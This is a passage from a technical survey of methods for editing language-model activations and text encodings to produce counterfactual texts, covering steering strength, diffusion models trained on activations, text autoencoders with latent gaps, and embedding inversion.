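| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82 | 25 | 88 | 82 |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
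| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

The mirror method preserved the model's abilities best but restored less honesty. The target method did well for compassion, but steering towards honesty with it lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, because many neutral tokens lie below the honesty boundary and the method pushed them too. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, didn't have this problem. In that model, fixed steering restored the most honesty, scoring 80, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method, and coherence was about equal.

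The title's claim about coherence needs some qualification. Every method lowered coherence by five to seven points when steering for honesty. The researchers also picked only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the model had with a good system prompt, which ruled out any setting where coherence collapsed.

MMLU scores were much more sensitive to steering here than in the work of Izawa and colleagues, possibly because Herbster and colleagues steered the prompt as well as the response, which disturbed the exam question. Steering only the response was safer for MMLU in principle but restored much less honesty, with scores of 38 to 42. Rewriting a review raises the same difficulty, because steering a prompt that contains the original review may change how the model reads the text it should preserve.

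The selective methods had a clearer advantage in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about hidden mistakes and 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. All three methods maintained the restored trait throughout, but with fixed steering towards compassion, coherence declined over the ten turns and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. Steered responses become part of the context for later ones, so a model that has begun to repeat itself has more repetitive text to continue from.

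### Steering tokens at random

Choosing the tokens carefully may not always be necessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steer each token with probability p and leave it alone otherwise:

h' = h + gαv, where g is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p

They built v from ten sparse-autoencoder features and tried to make text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens reduced toxicity over 95% as much as steering all of them. For fear and sadness, it took 70% of the tokens to get over 75% of the full effect. Gemma-2-2B needed even denser steering for fear. Its average fear probability rose by 0.11 with half of the tokens steered and by 0.25 with 90% steered.

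Perplexity and repetition both increased with the share of tokens steered, p, so skipping some tokens made the text more fluent. But it also weakens the intervention, as does lowering the steering strength, α. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best α rises as p falls, and they describe α and p as substitutes. Showing that random gaps are useful in themselves would require comparing them with steering every token at a lower α that has the same effect on the concept.

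All the reported runs also used three safeguards. One rescales the steered activation to its original length, another limits its position along the concept direction, and the third penalises repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, these reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third, so some of the fluency comes from the safeguards. Random token sampling adds a second source of variation between runs.

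### Why a range that works for a chatbot can be too coarse for a counterfactual

A counterfactual has to keep nearly everything in one particular text, whereas a chatbot with a cheerful persona can phrase an answer in many acceptable ways. Scores for concept and coherence, like those in AxBench, don't measure how much of the original text is kept. Herbster and colleagues came closer by measuring how similar steered responses were to those of a well-instructed model, but two texts can be similar overall and still differ in the detail that changes a classifier's answer.

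Sample texts from Eshraghi and colleagues show how much steering can change a model's output. Without steering, Llama or Gemma (the example doesn't specify which) continued the opening "Keep in mind this" with a programming tutorial.

The model wrote about a frightening hike after a bear attack when every token was steered towards fear, and about catching COVID when half the tokens were. In both cases, a classifier's probability of fear rose from 0.018 to 0.98, which counts as successful emotional steering. But neither text is a useful counterfactual, because the subject changed along with the emotion.

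Their toxicity example kept much more of the original text. In a chat log, steering turned a profane complaint about being depressed into "im so tired of this", and otherwise only the timestamps changed. The toxicity score dropped from 0.17 to about 0.0001. This is close to a good counterfactual, perhaps because removing one phrase was enough to make the log less toxic, while making a text fearful requires adding something to fear.

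The toy model from earlier helps explain why a suitable strength may not exist. There, "rude" changes to "friendly" at α ≈ 0.71. Now suppose that earlier in the review "lobster" scores 0.2 points above "salmon", and that steering happens to close this gap by 0.4 points per unit of α. "Lobster" then changes to "salmon" at α = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so any α large enough to make the waiter friendly also changes the dish. A coherency score would not reveal this unwanted change, because the review is coherent with either dish.

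A chatbot's developer can also use one α that works well on average, but someone explaining a decision needs a strength that works for the particular text. When Subramani and colleagues steered short reviews, the right multiple varied from sentence to sentence. Finding a usable counterfactual therefore means trying several strengths on each text and checking every result for coherence and changes in content.

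## Sampling activations and correcting them with a learned model

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence under strong steering to activations leaving the manifold. If they are right, training a second model on ordinary activations and using it to pull steered ones back should help. Farid and colleagues did something similar for images, using a diffusion model to keep their edits realistic. A model trained on activations could also generate new ones.

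### Why a random vector is not a random text

When a language model samples text, each token depends on the earlier ones. The simplest way to sample an activation, by contrast, draws each coordinate independently, matching only its mean and variance. Subramani and colleagues tried this for sentence vectors, with little success.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a review describes a friendly waiter and −1 if it describes a rude one. The second is 1 if the customer plans to come back and −1 if not. Half of all reviews are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so each number has mean 0 and variance 1. If we draw both numbers independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, they have opposite signs half the time, which never happens in these reviews.

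We can also match the covariance, which measures how the two numbers vary together. In this example, the two numbers are then equal in every draw. But 38% of the draws now have both numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no reviews either.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a real model. They drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as 32,000 activations from an early layer of GPT-2. They then moved real activations step by step towards either another real activation or a random vector, and recorded the effect on the last layer. The effect was small at first and then rose sharply. On average, the steepest rise came at step 41 towards real activations and step 52 towards random vectors, although both kinds of target were about equally far away.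 Real activations also had wider plateaus around them, which are regions where a small change has little effect.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) raises a problem with comparing directions in this way. A step from one activation towards another also subtracts some of the original activation, which may explain part of the difference. This objection applies less to the plateau result, which comes from comparing starting points.

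Even a perfect model of single activations would leave out the dependencies between tokens. If we draw ten activations separately, each may be ordinary by itself, but one may fit a restaurant review and the next an article about tax law.

The layers depend on one another too. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it gives a different answer. This hardly changed the answer, and had less than 2% of the effect of also replacing the activations at all the remaining layers. They tested only two combinations of model and task, but the result held in both.

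### Training a model on a billion activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which they call Generative Latent Priors (GLPs), on the activations of two Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. To collect training data, they ran Llama on web documents containing a billion tokens and recorded the middle layer's activation at each token. The GLP receives these activations one at a time, with no information about the neighbouring tokens.

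Training mixes each activation with random noise:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here z₀ is the activation, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1; ε is Gaussian noise; and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the difference between the noise and the activation. This form of diffusion training is called flow matching.

For example, take the activation (1, 1), the noise (−0.4, 0.8) and t = 0.5. The mixture is (0.3, 0.9), and the correct prediction is (−1.4, −0.2). Subtracting half of that from the mixture gives (1, 1) again. However, a different activation with different noise could have produced the same mixture, so the network can only learn the average of the possible answers. Sampling therefore takes many small steps. It starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves to a slightly smaller value t':

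z_t' = z_t − (t − t')û,

where û is the network's prediction. At t = 0 the result is a new activation. In the review example, a perfectly trained network would turn any noise into either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

Nobody can tell whether an activation is realistic by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, the measure used in FID scores for images. A lower distance means a closer match.

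| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best GLP, starting from noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rebuilding real activations | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A normal distribution like the one Giglemiani and colleagues used matches both by design, so it should score better than the GLP, even though its vectors don't behave like real activations. Luo and colleagues also plotted activations along the two directions in which they vary most. The GLP's activations looked like real ones after about 20 sampling steps, but the autoencoder's also looked real.

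Another test measured how well the later layers could use the GLP's output. The researchers mixed real activations half and half with noise, had the GLP remove the noise, and put the results back into Llama 8B at every token. Llama's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. This is good evidence that the GLP can repair a damaged activation, but little evidence about activations drawn from pure noise, because half of each mixture was real.

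Larger GLPs with more training did better. For Llama 1B, the training loss closely followed

L = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169),

where C is the amount of computation. Halving the distance to the floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. Steering results improved as the loss fell. The largest of these GLPs has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model whose activations it learned.

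### Pulling a steered activation back

Luo and colleagues correct a steered activation by mixing it with an equal share of noise and then running the second half of the sampling process, from t = 0.5 to 0, in 20 steps. The noise hides unusual details, and the GLP fills in more typical ones. More noise allows larger corrections but preserves less of the steered activation.

Corrected texts expressed the intended concept more strongly than uncorrected texts of equal fluency. This held in tests with sentiment directions, three persona directions and 500 sparse-autoencoder features. The benefit was greatest when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

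The sentiment examples show how the correction can reduce repetition. When Llama was steered towards positive sentiment without correction, it continued the words "as a young child," with "I was a very good student" three times in a row. The corrected version described being fascinated by the story of a little girl with a disability. Another uncorrected text repeated zeros after "to build a new 1,000", while the corrected one described a railway line 1,000 km long. The railway text is much more readable, though not obviously more positive.

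In the evil persona examples, the corrected and uncorrected versions were equally fluent, but both scored only 34 out of 100. In one autoencoder example, the prompt was to solve a cubic equation, and the feature stood for proper nouns and significant dates. The uncorrected answer was a long list of multiple-choice options. The corrected answer was a story about a man who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983, which fits the feature better but doesn't solve the equation.

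### Whether the correction weakens the steering

In the example, a review at (−1, −1) describes a rude waiter and a customer who won't return. Adding (2, 0) makes the waiter friendly and gives (1, −1), a combination that no review in the example has. If we mix this point with an equal share of noise and remove the noise with a perfectly trained network, it ends at (1, 1) half the time and at (−1, −1) the other half. So the correction either makes the customer want to return as well or undoes the steering. Adding (3, 0) instead raises the chance of ending at (1, 1) to 76%.

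In a real model, thousands of other coordinates help to identify the activation under the noise, so complete reversals should be rarer. We can't tell from Luo and colleagues' comparisons at equal fluency how much of the intended change remains after correction, because the corrected texts often used stronger steering. In the sentiment examples, the vector added for the corrected texts was 1.6 times as long as a typical activation, compared with 1.2 times for the uncorrected texts.

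Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, compared steering with and without the correction at equal strength. They trained a GLP on a small model that predicts missing amino acids in a protein, much as a language model predicts words. They then steered proteins towards higher or lower hydrophobicity (how strongly they repel water) and measured the gap between the two results. When the added vector was 0.13 times as long as a typical activation, the gap was 0.11 without the correction and 0.97 with it. At 0.64 times, the gap was 1.40 without the correction and 3.38 with it. The correction strengthened the steering here, perhaps because the protein model responds more reliably to activations like those it had in training.

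But the correction also changed proteins when there was no steering. It raised hydrophobicity by 1.15 in proteins that started low and by 0.54 in those that started high. Resampling the amino acids without the correction moved both groups towards the middle, raising the first by 0.35 and lowering the second by 0.28. Pulling activations towards typical ones evidently raises hydrophobicity by itself. If a correction for text also shifted the output in one direction, someone comparing an original review with a steered and corrected one could mistake this shift for the effect of the concept. To separate the two, they would need a third version that was corrected but not steered.

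In Shih and colleagues' two tests, the steering vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the median natural change between the two tasks, and vectors scaled to the natural size had almost no effect. If steering works only because the vector is unnaturally large, a correction that makes the activation natural again could also remove the effect.

### Guiding the flow with an instruction

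A GLP has no information about what an edit is for. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also give their model a written instruction, such as "Be evil" or a list of requirements for an email. They trained it on activations from about 270,000 labelled examples, turning each label into a short text. The model also receives the layer and the token's position, but not the activations at other tokens.

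To edit an activation, UniSteer first runs the flow partway back towards noise, using a description of the current text. It then runs the flow forwards using a description of the desired text. Cao and colleagues changed the class of handwritten digits in a similar way. UniSteer adds no random noise, so if both descriptions are the same, the activation should return close to where it started. This should avoid much of the drift that Hinjos and Urcelay found.

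*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) explains that adding the same concept direction to every activation only lines up the averages of two groups, while a flow can in principle turn one whole distribution into another. It also notes that training in activation space can fail and produce flows that push activations towards infinity.

The table gives UniSteer's scores on a persona test and on AxBench. In the persona test, a language model rated how strongly each response showed a trait, from 0 to 100. AxBench scores again run from 0 to 2.

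| Method | Persona, Llama 1B | Persona, Qwen 1.5B | Persona, Qwen 7B | AxBench, Llama 1B | AxBench, Qwen 1.5B | AxBench, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19 | 4 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means | 67 | 28 | 81 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LoReFT | 21 | 55 | 43 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| UniSteer | 72 | 78 | 82 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

For each language model, a single UniSteer model handled every trait and concept, while the other methods needed separate training for each trait or concept. The persona scores are hard to compare directly because they average only the responses with a coherence score above 40 out of 100, so a method could get a high average even if most of its responses were excluded.

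Shi and colleagues also leave prompting out of the comparison, although prompting did best when Wu and colleagues ran AxBench. The omission matters more for UniSteer than for other steering methods, because its user has already written an instruction and could simply put it in the prompt. Another of their tests gives some idea of what editing adds to prompts that already list up to five or ten requirements. A response counted as a success only if it met every requirement that a program could check. Editing raised Qwen 7B's success rate from 10.4% to 13.1% on prompts with up to ten requirements, but left it at 21.5% on those with up to five. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing can disturb a model that is already following its instructions.

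UniSteer users still have to choose how strongly to steer. One setting determines how far back towards noise the flow runs, which was halfway for personas and 60% of the way for AxBench. A second, called guidance, multiplies the difference that the instruction makes to the flow. For AxBench, Shi and colleagues tried factors from 50 to 70. Factors that large exaggerate the instruction's effect far beyond what the flow learned, so the edited activation may no longer be likely.

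### From a likely activation to a sensible text

An activation can be nearly right and still lead to bad predictions. In *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) replaced the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B with a diffusion model that rebuilds the layer 3 activations from the preceding text. The original later layers then predicted the next token, and perplexity rose from 6.5 to 136. In a much shorter training run, the diffusion model's squared error was 99% smaller than that of an ordinary network of about the same size, but its perplexity was still about 2,080. Rebuilding activations from text is harder than the GLP's task, which starts from a partly intact activation.

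Using a language model's later layers as the decoder seems better than turning denoised vectors directly into tokens. Text generated by a smaller version of Kong and colleagues' system had a perplexity of 138 under GPT-2, compared with 683 for text from Diffusion-LM, an earlier system that denoises the tokens' starting vectors.

In the protein experiment, Hinjos and Urcelay followed corrected activations through to finished sequences. They used the GLP's loss to measure how unusual an activation was. Strong steering raised the loss from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction brought it back to 0.94. But when they fed the finished proteins into the model again, those made with correction were no more typical than those made without it. Once the model has chosen an amino acid, it computes new activations from the sequence and doesn't keep the corrected vector. The same happens with words, though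 a protein model that fills in gaps over many rounds may lose more of the correction than a language model that writes each token once.

Correcting each position separately also can't coordinate distant parts. Hinjos and Urcelay could increase the share of helices, which depend mostly on neighbouring amino acids, but they never got a complete zinc finger, a structure in which four particular amino acids far apart in the chain hold a metal ion. A review has similar long-range requirements. If the waiter becomes friendly, the complaint to the manager no longer fits. The GLP and UniSteer both edit one activation at a time, so the language model itself has to make any adjustments between distant parts of the text. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together as a next step.

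A coherent result can also differ substantially from the unedited text. In one of UniSteer's examples, the prompt asked for a bakery's promotional email containing "artisan breads" once and "handmade bread" once. The unedited email met neither requirement and the edited one met both, but much of the other wording changed too. Qwen always picked the most likely token in this test, so random sampling can't explain the extra changes.

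A model of ordinary activations can work against a minimal edit. To find out whether a restaurant lost its fifth star because of the rude waiter, we need a review with a friendly waiter and a customer who still won't return. This review is at the point (1, −1), and the correction moves it away from there because the combination is unusual.

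## Text autoencoders and the gaps in their latent spaces

Unlike an ordinary language model, a text autoencoder has an encoder that turns a whole review into one code and a decoder that turns the code back into a review. In principle, one can then edit text the way StylEx edits pictures.

### The variational autoencoder

The usual design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which already worked well for images. For each text x, the encoder gives a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. The cloud is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the code. Training draws one code z from the cloud, computes how probable the decoder finds the original text given z, and adjusts both networks to increase

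average of log p(x | z) − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the text's cloud, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the text. The KL divergence in the second term measures how much the cloud differs from p(z). This penalty pulls the clouds of all texts into one region around the origin. If they fill that region, one can draw a new code from p(z) and decode it into a new text. The number β, which is 1 in the standard version, sets the weight of the penalty.

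For one number in the code, the KL divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

Suppose a review that mentions a friendly waiter has μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 in some dimension. The penalty is then about 2.3, so using this dimension lowers the loss only if it makes the review at least e^2.3, or about ten, times as probable.

A strong decoder may not need help from the code, because it can predict each word quite well from the words before it. The encoder can then avoid the penalty by giving every text the same cloud, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. This is called posterior collapse. The decoder still writes fluent text, but the code contains nothing about the review, so moving the code has no effect.

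One remedy is to start training with β at 0 and raise it gradually. Another is to update the encoder more often than the decoder. A third, called free bits, replaces the KL term with a fixed minimum whenever the term falls below that minimum, so removing the last of the information from the code doesn't lower the loss. But a code that describes its text well can still be hard to edit.

### The latent vacancy hypothesis

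Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, tried to change the sentiment of sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews. Their VAE encoded each sentence as 80 numbers and used β = 0.35 and extra encoder training to prevent collapse. It was trained without sentiment labels, but one of the 80 numbers predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy. The others had about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

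They then shifted this one number by one or two standard deviations, or to the most extreme value in the training data. In their example, the original sentence is a complaint that a pizza has no toppings and lacks flavour. The smallest shift gives another complaint, now about a lack of "pittsburgh sauce". After the middle shift, the pizza is "more than fresh" but the food still lacks flavour. The largest shift gives a positive sentence about service and food in Charlotte that doesn't mention pizza.

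The table shows how often a classifier found the desired sentiment and how much of the original wording remained, as measured by BLEU. The last row is for a repaired model, CP-VAE.

| Edit | Desired sentiment | Overlap with original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 27% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57% | 11.7 |
| Most extreme value | 88% | 4.6 |
| CP-VAE | 60% | 33.7 |

BLEU is a rough guide here, because a good rewrite can use different words. When people rewrote Yelp sentences with the opposite sentiment, their versions scored only 25.3. But a score of 4.6 means almost none of the original phrasing is left.

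Xu and colleagues explain these failures with the latent vacancy hypothesis. The decoder learns to decode only codes from the clouds of training texts. If those clouds leave parts of the latent space empty, an edit can move a code into a gap where the decoder's output is unpredictable. Off-manifold activations cause a similar problem in an ordinary language model.

To test this, they estimated how densely the training clouds cover each point, and compared 1,000 test codes before and after the edits. The edited codes lay in sparser regions, and the difference grew with the size of the shift. Lower density alone doesn't show that there are gaps, because density also falls towards the edge of a cloud without gaps. In a standard normal distribution, moving one coordinate from 0 to 4 reduces the density by a factor of about 3,000.

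In a second, more direct test for gaps, 100,000 codes were sampled, and an algorithm called mapper grouped nearby codes into clusters and linked clusters that overlapped. If the codes form one connected region, the linked clusters form a single piece. For a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, they did, apart from some noise. For the text VAE, they formed many separate pieces, however coarse or fine the grouping. This supports the hypothesis, although the test used only 16 of the text code's 80 numbers, and handwritten characters are much simpler than photographs.

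### Confining the code to a triangle

CP-VAE is designed to have no gaps in the part of the space where the edits happen. It splits the code into 16 numbers for broad properties, such as sentiment, and 64 for everything else. The mean of the 16-number part must be a weighted average of three learned vectors:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃,

where the weights p are never negative and add up to 1. The mean therefore always lies in the triangle with corners e₁, e₂ and e₃. (With more corners the shape is called a simplex.) One extra training term keeps the three vectors at right angles, so that the corners stay apart. Another pushes different sentences towards different points, so that they fill the triangle.

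Xu and colleagues edited a sentence by replacing its 16-number part with the corner for the desired sentiment and keeping the other 64 numbers. Training needed no labels, but they used ten positive and ten negative sentences to match corners to sentiments. The edits hardly changed the density, and they kept more of the wording than even the smallest shift in the ordinary VAE. Without the first extra term, the share of successful edits fell from 60% to 11%, because the positive and negative corners coincided. Without the second, it fell to 12%, because the sentences left much of the triangle empty.

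The last result is the best evidence that gaps cause problems, since it comes from removing only the term that fills them. The comparison with the ordinary VAE is less clear, because CP-VAE also splits the code and computes the 16-number part from pretrained word vectors.

Some of the edits are nearly ideal. One version of CP-VAE changed only "best" to "worst" in "this was the best i have ever had!" Others add new subjects. A complaint about rude staff became praise for a restaurant's "birthdays" and "excellent music", so comparing a classifier's outputs on the two texts wouldn't show whether it had reacted to the rudeness. A system based on GPT-2 and trained with sentiment labels did better on Yelp, with the desired sentiment in 86% of its edits and a BLEU score of 45.

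### Looking for holes through the decoder

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, object that a map of the training codes doesn't show what the decoder does between them. They define a hole by its effect on the output. Moving along a line in small steps, they decode each code and compute

distance between neighbouring outputs / distance between their codes.

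A hole is a place where this ratio is unusually large, so that a tiny step changes the text a great deal.

Checking every part of a 32-dimensional space would take far too long, so the researchers reduced the codes to eight dimensions, drew a small box around the codes of eight training texts, and searched along lines inside it. Whenever they found a hole, they searched along new lines through it, because holes tend to cluster. They collected 10,000 holes for each of the 20 combinations of five VAEs and four datasets.

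Holes were common even in these small boxes. Models with denser holes also produced text with higher perplexity, and the correlations were at least 0.7 in absolute value on every dataset. The holes may not have caused the poor text, since a badly trained model could have both problems.

Li and colleagues then compared text decoded at the holes with text decoded right next to them. For the basic VAE on Yelp, the average perplexity was 428 at the holes and 386 beside them. For the best of the five models, it was 298 and 294. Real sentences usually score in the tens, and an untrained decoder scored about 18,000. The text was therefore poor almost everywhere and only slightly worse at the holes.

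They conclude that, judged by the decoder's output, the holes aren't really vacant and the latent vacancy hypothesis is wrong. But beating an untrained decoder is a very easy test. A trained decoder can produce passable grammar while ignoring the code completely, as it does after posterior collapse, so grammatical output doesn't show that the code at a hole means anything.

The two papers also cover different regions of the latent space. Xu and colleagues moved codes far from where they started, while Li and colleagues searched small boxes between real texts. The same decoder could jump abruptly between sentences near the training codes and also fail far from them.

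A counterfactual should be a small edit of the original text, so abrupt changes between neighbouring points matter more than bad grammar. In one pair of neighbouring points, the point in the hole decoded to a sentence about a crowd smiling at people, and the other to one about an old man playing with his dogs. Both sentences are fine, but neither is a small edit of the other. Text is discrete, so some jump is unavoidable, but here a small step in the latent space changed the whole sentence.

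### Starting from a pretrained language model

Both of these studies trained small recurrent networks from scratch. In *AdaVAE*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead built the encoder and decoder from GPT-2. They removed the encoder's restriction that each token can only use earlier ones, so that every token's activation can reflect the whole text. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed and trained small added layers, which came to less than 15% of the parameters.

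A pretrained decoder is very good at predicting the next word, so the risk of collapse is high. AdaVAE lets every attention layer in the decoder attend to the code as if the code were an extra token in the context. Tu and colleagues also used free bits, raised β from 0 to 1 in four cycles, and trained only the encoder's side for the first sixth of the steps. The reviews in their general Yelp dataset averaged 96 words, but for changing style they used a set of short Yelp reviews that averaged nine.

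Autoencoders can now encode much longer texts. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) splits a small language model in two at a middle layer. The method adds 256 extra tokens after the text and uses their activations at that layer as the code. The later layers then reconstruct the text from the code alone. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, this exactly reproduced 97% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens (about 760 words), compared with 13% for an earlier autoencoder with 15 times as many parameters.

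Their model avoids collapse partly because it applies the KL penalty differently. The penalty compares the standard normal distribution with the distribution of codes across a whole batch of texts, rather than with the distribution for each text. This pushes the codes as a group towards a normal distribution without penalizing the model for encoding an individual text precisely.

The code is also very large, with 256 vectors of 896 numbers each, or about 229,000 numbers, whether the text has ten words or 700. The same model trained with 64 vectors didn't reproduce a single text. Yet compressing the finished 256-vector codes to 64 vectors and expanding them again still gave perfect copies 34% of the time. This suggests that 64 vectors can hold much of the text, but the model couldn't learn to use them directly.

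One benefit is that the decoder adds almost no randomness. Pathak and colleagues tested this on image captions, using codes from a separate diffusion model. When they decoded one code five times with random sampling, the captions differed in 1.6% of their words on average. Captions decoded from five different codes for the same picture differed in 83% of their words. If reviews behave the same way, decoding an unedited code would return nearly the original review, which an ordinary language model can't guarantee at α = 0.

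### What lies between two texts

An autoencoder that copies sentences accurately may not have a usable space between their codes. Pathak and colleagues averaged the codes of pairs of sentences and decoded the midpoints. Combining a sentence about a tabby cat beside a cup of tea and a novel with one about a golden retriever beside coffee and a newspaper gave a "golden cat" with coffee and a novel. The output is fluent, but it mixes phrases from the two originals instead of averaging their meanings.

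The midpoints between less similar sentences decoded to worse text. One pair argued for and against protected bike lanes, which is close to the kind of reversal needed for a counterfactual. Their midpoint decoded to a sentence supporting the lanes because "safer roads slow emergency injuries". The midpoint between a sentence about a legal memorandum and one about a fairy tale decoded to a jumble of both.

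This happens even though the decoder tolerates random noise. In the Qwen version, adding noise about as large as the codes' own variation left 99.9% of the words unchanged. The decoder can evidently correct random errors, but it treats a step towards another text as real information.

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between copying text faithfully, keeping the code short and keeping the space smooth, and explains part of the reason for it. If the decoder must recover every exact word from a slightly noisy code, the codes of similar texts have to stay far apart. The paper's encoder is instead trained with a decoder that has to reproduce GPT-2's activations for the text. Similar texts have similar activations, so the decoder can output an average of the two with tolerable error, and their codes can lie close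 together. A separate decoder then turns the activations into words.

They train this encoder together with the diffusion model that generates new codes, so the latent space adapts to what the diffusion model can handle. To test smoothness, they decoded 101 points on the line between the codes of two 128-token texts, for 100 such pairs. The decoded text was least fluent around the middle, as one would expect if the line crosses a gap. But the highest perplexity was about a third of that of an otherwise identical system whose encoder didn't adapt to the diffusion model. So the severity of the gaps depends on how the encoder is trained.

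New texts also became easier to sample. When a diffusion model generated the codes, the 128-token texts decoded from them had a perplexity of 66, compared with 99 for a system that smooths its latent space before training the diffusion model. However, decoding fluent text from a point halfway between two texts' codes doesn't show that an edit would change one property and keep the rest, and Meshchaninov and colleagues didn't test edits.

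### Whether edits keep the content

In *EdiText*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did test edits. Their autoencoder gives each text a code of 32 vectors with 64 numbers each, and a diffusion model learns to generate codes for a given label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". To edit a text, they add noise to its code and have the diffusion model remove the noise using the desired label. The amount of noise, from 0 to 250 steps, controls how much can change. The table shows the results for making toxic replies harmless.

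| Steps of noise | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Overlap with original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.81 | 100 |
| 125 | 0.81 | 73 |
| 150 | 0.79 | 59 |
| 175 | 0.58 | 35 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 225 | 0.00 | 1 |

Over the first 150 steps, the wording changes considerably but the toxicity hardly changes. Most of the original text has been lost by the time most of the toxicity is removed. The Yelp experiment five years earlier showed the same pattern with a much weaker generator.

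Another method starts from pure noise but gives the diffusion model the original code as a hint for most of the process. At its gentlest setting, it reduced toxicity to 0.12 with a BLEU score of 15, about twice the first method's score at similar toxicity. Prompting Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model from 2024, to rewrite the replies gave a toxicity of 0.35 and a BLEU score of 31.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats the alternatives, but this depends on the measure of overlap. They rely mainly on Hamming distance, which compares two texts position by position. One word added near the beginning can make everything after it count as changed, which penalizes a model that rewrites freely. The small prompted model offers a better compromise by BLEU than the first method does at 175 steps.

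A sample edit in the other direction shows how narrow the useful range of noise is. The original reply thanks someone for raising a valid concern and recommends considering all the information before deciding. With 125 steps of noise, "that" becomes "it" near the end and almost nothing else changes. With 200, the reply calls the concern a terrible idea and says "Shame on you", but it still discusses what to consider before deciding, so it is a reasonable counterfactual. With 225, the reply becomes a rant about a book and a Barbie doll.

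People also rated how well emails kept their original content when the sentiment was changed to negative. Lee and colleagues' first method scored 2.78 out of 5 at 175 steps, and the prompted Qwen scored 2.54, a difference within the margin of error. At 175 steps, a classifier found the desired sentiment in only 61% of the emails.

The sample edits are two to five sentences long, and the Yelp edits were single sentences. Pathak and colleagues can encode 760 words, but they only decoded midpoints between single sentences and didn't try to change a property such as sentiment. Their diffusion model generates codes for captions of about 165 words, so one could try the same kind of editing on a full restaurant review. The edit would have to preserve far more detail than in a short reply, in a latent space built for copying text rather than for smooth movement.

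## Decoding a shifted embedding with a separately trained model

Text autoencoders learn to encode and decode together. But many good encoders already exist on their own, because search systems use them to find passages with similar meanings. Researchers can leave such an encoder unchanged and train a decoder for it afterwards. Editing a text s then takes three steps:

s' = inverse(f(encode(s)))

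The encoder turns the text s into an embedding, a function f changes the embedding, and the decoder, or inverter, writes the new text s' from it. GTR-base, a search encoder from 2021, represents any text as a single vector of 768 numbers, so f only has to change that vector. However, nobody designed these encoders' embeddings to be decoded, and 768 numbers may not hold every detail of a long review.

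### Guessing the text and correcting the guess

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built an inverter called Vec2Text to show that stored embeddings can leak private text. Given an embedding e, it looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(encode(x), e)

Trying every possible text would take forever, so they trained two small language models. One makes a first guess from the embedding alone. The other improves the guess in a loop:

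1. Encode the current guess, which gives an embedding ê.
2. Give the model e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess.
3. Let it write a new guess, and start again.

A search can also keep several guesses in each round and continue from those whose embeddings are closest to e.

For 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, the first guess had a BLEU score of 32 and never matched the passage exactly. After 50 rounds of the loop, 41% of the guesses were exact copies, and adding the search raised this to 92%. No language model could reproduce that many passages from general knowledge, so the embedding of a short text must contain nearly all of its wording.

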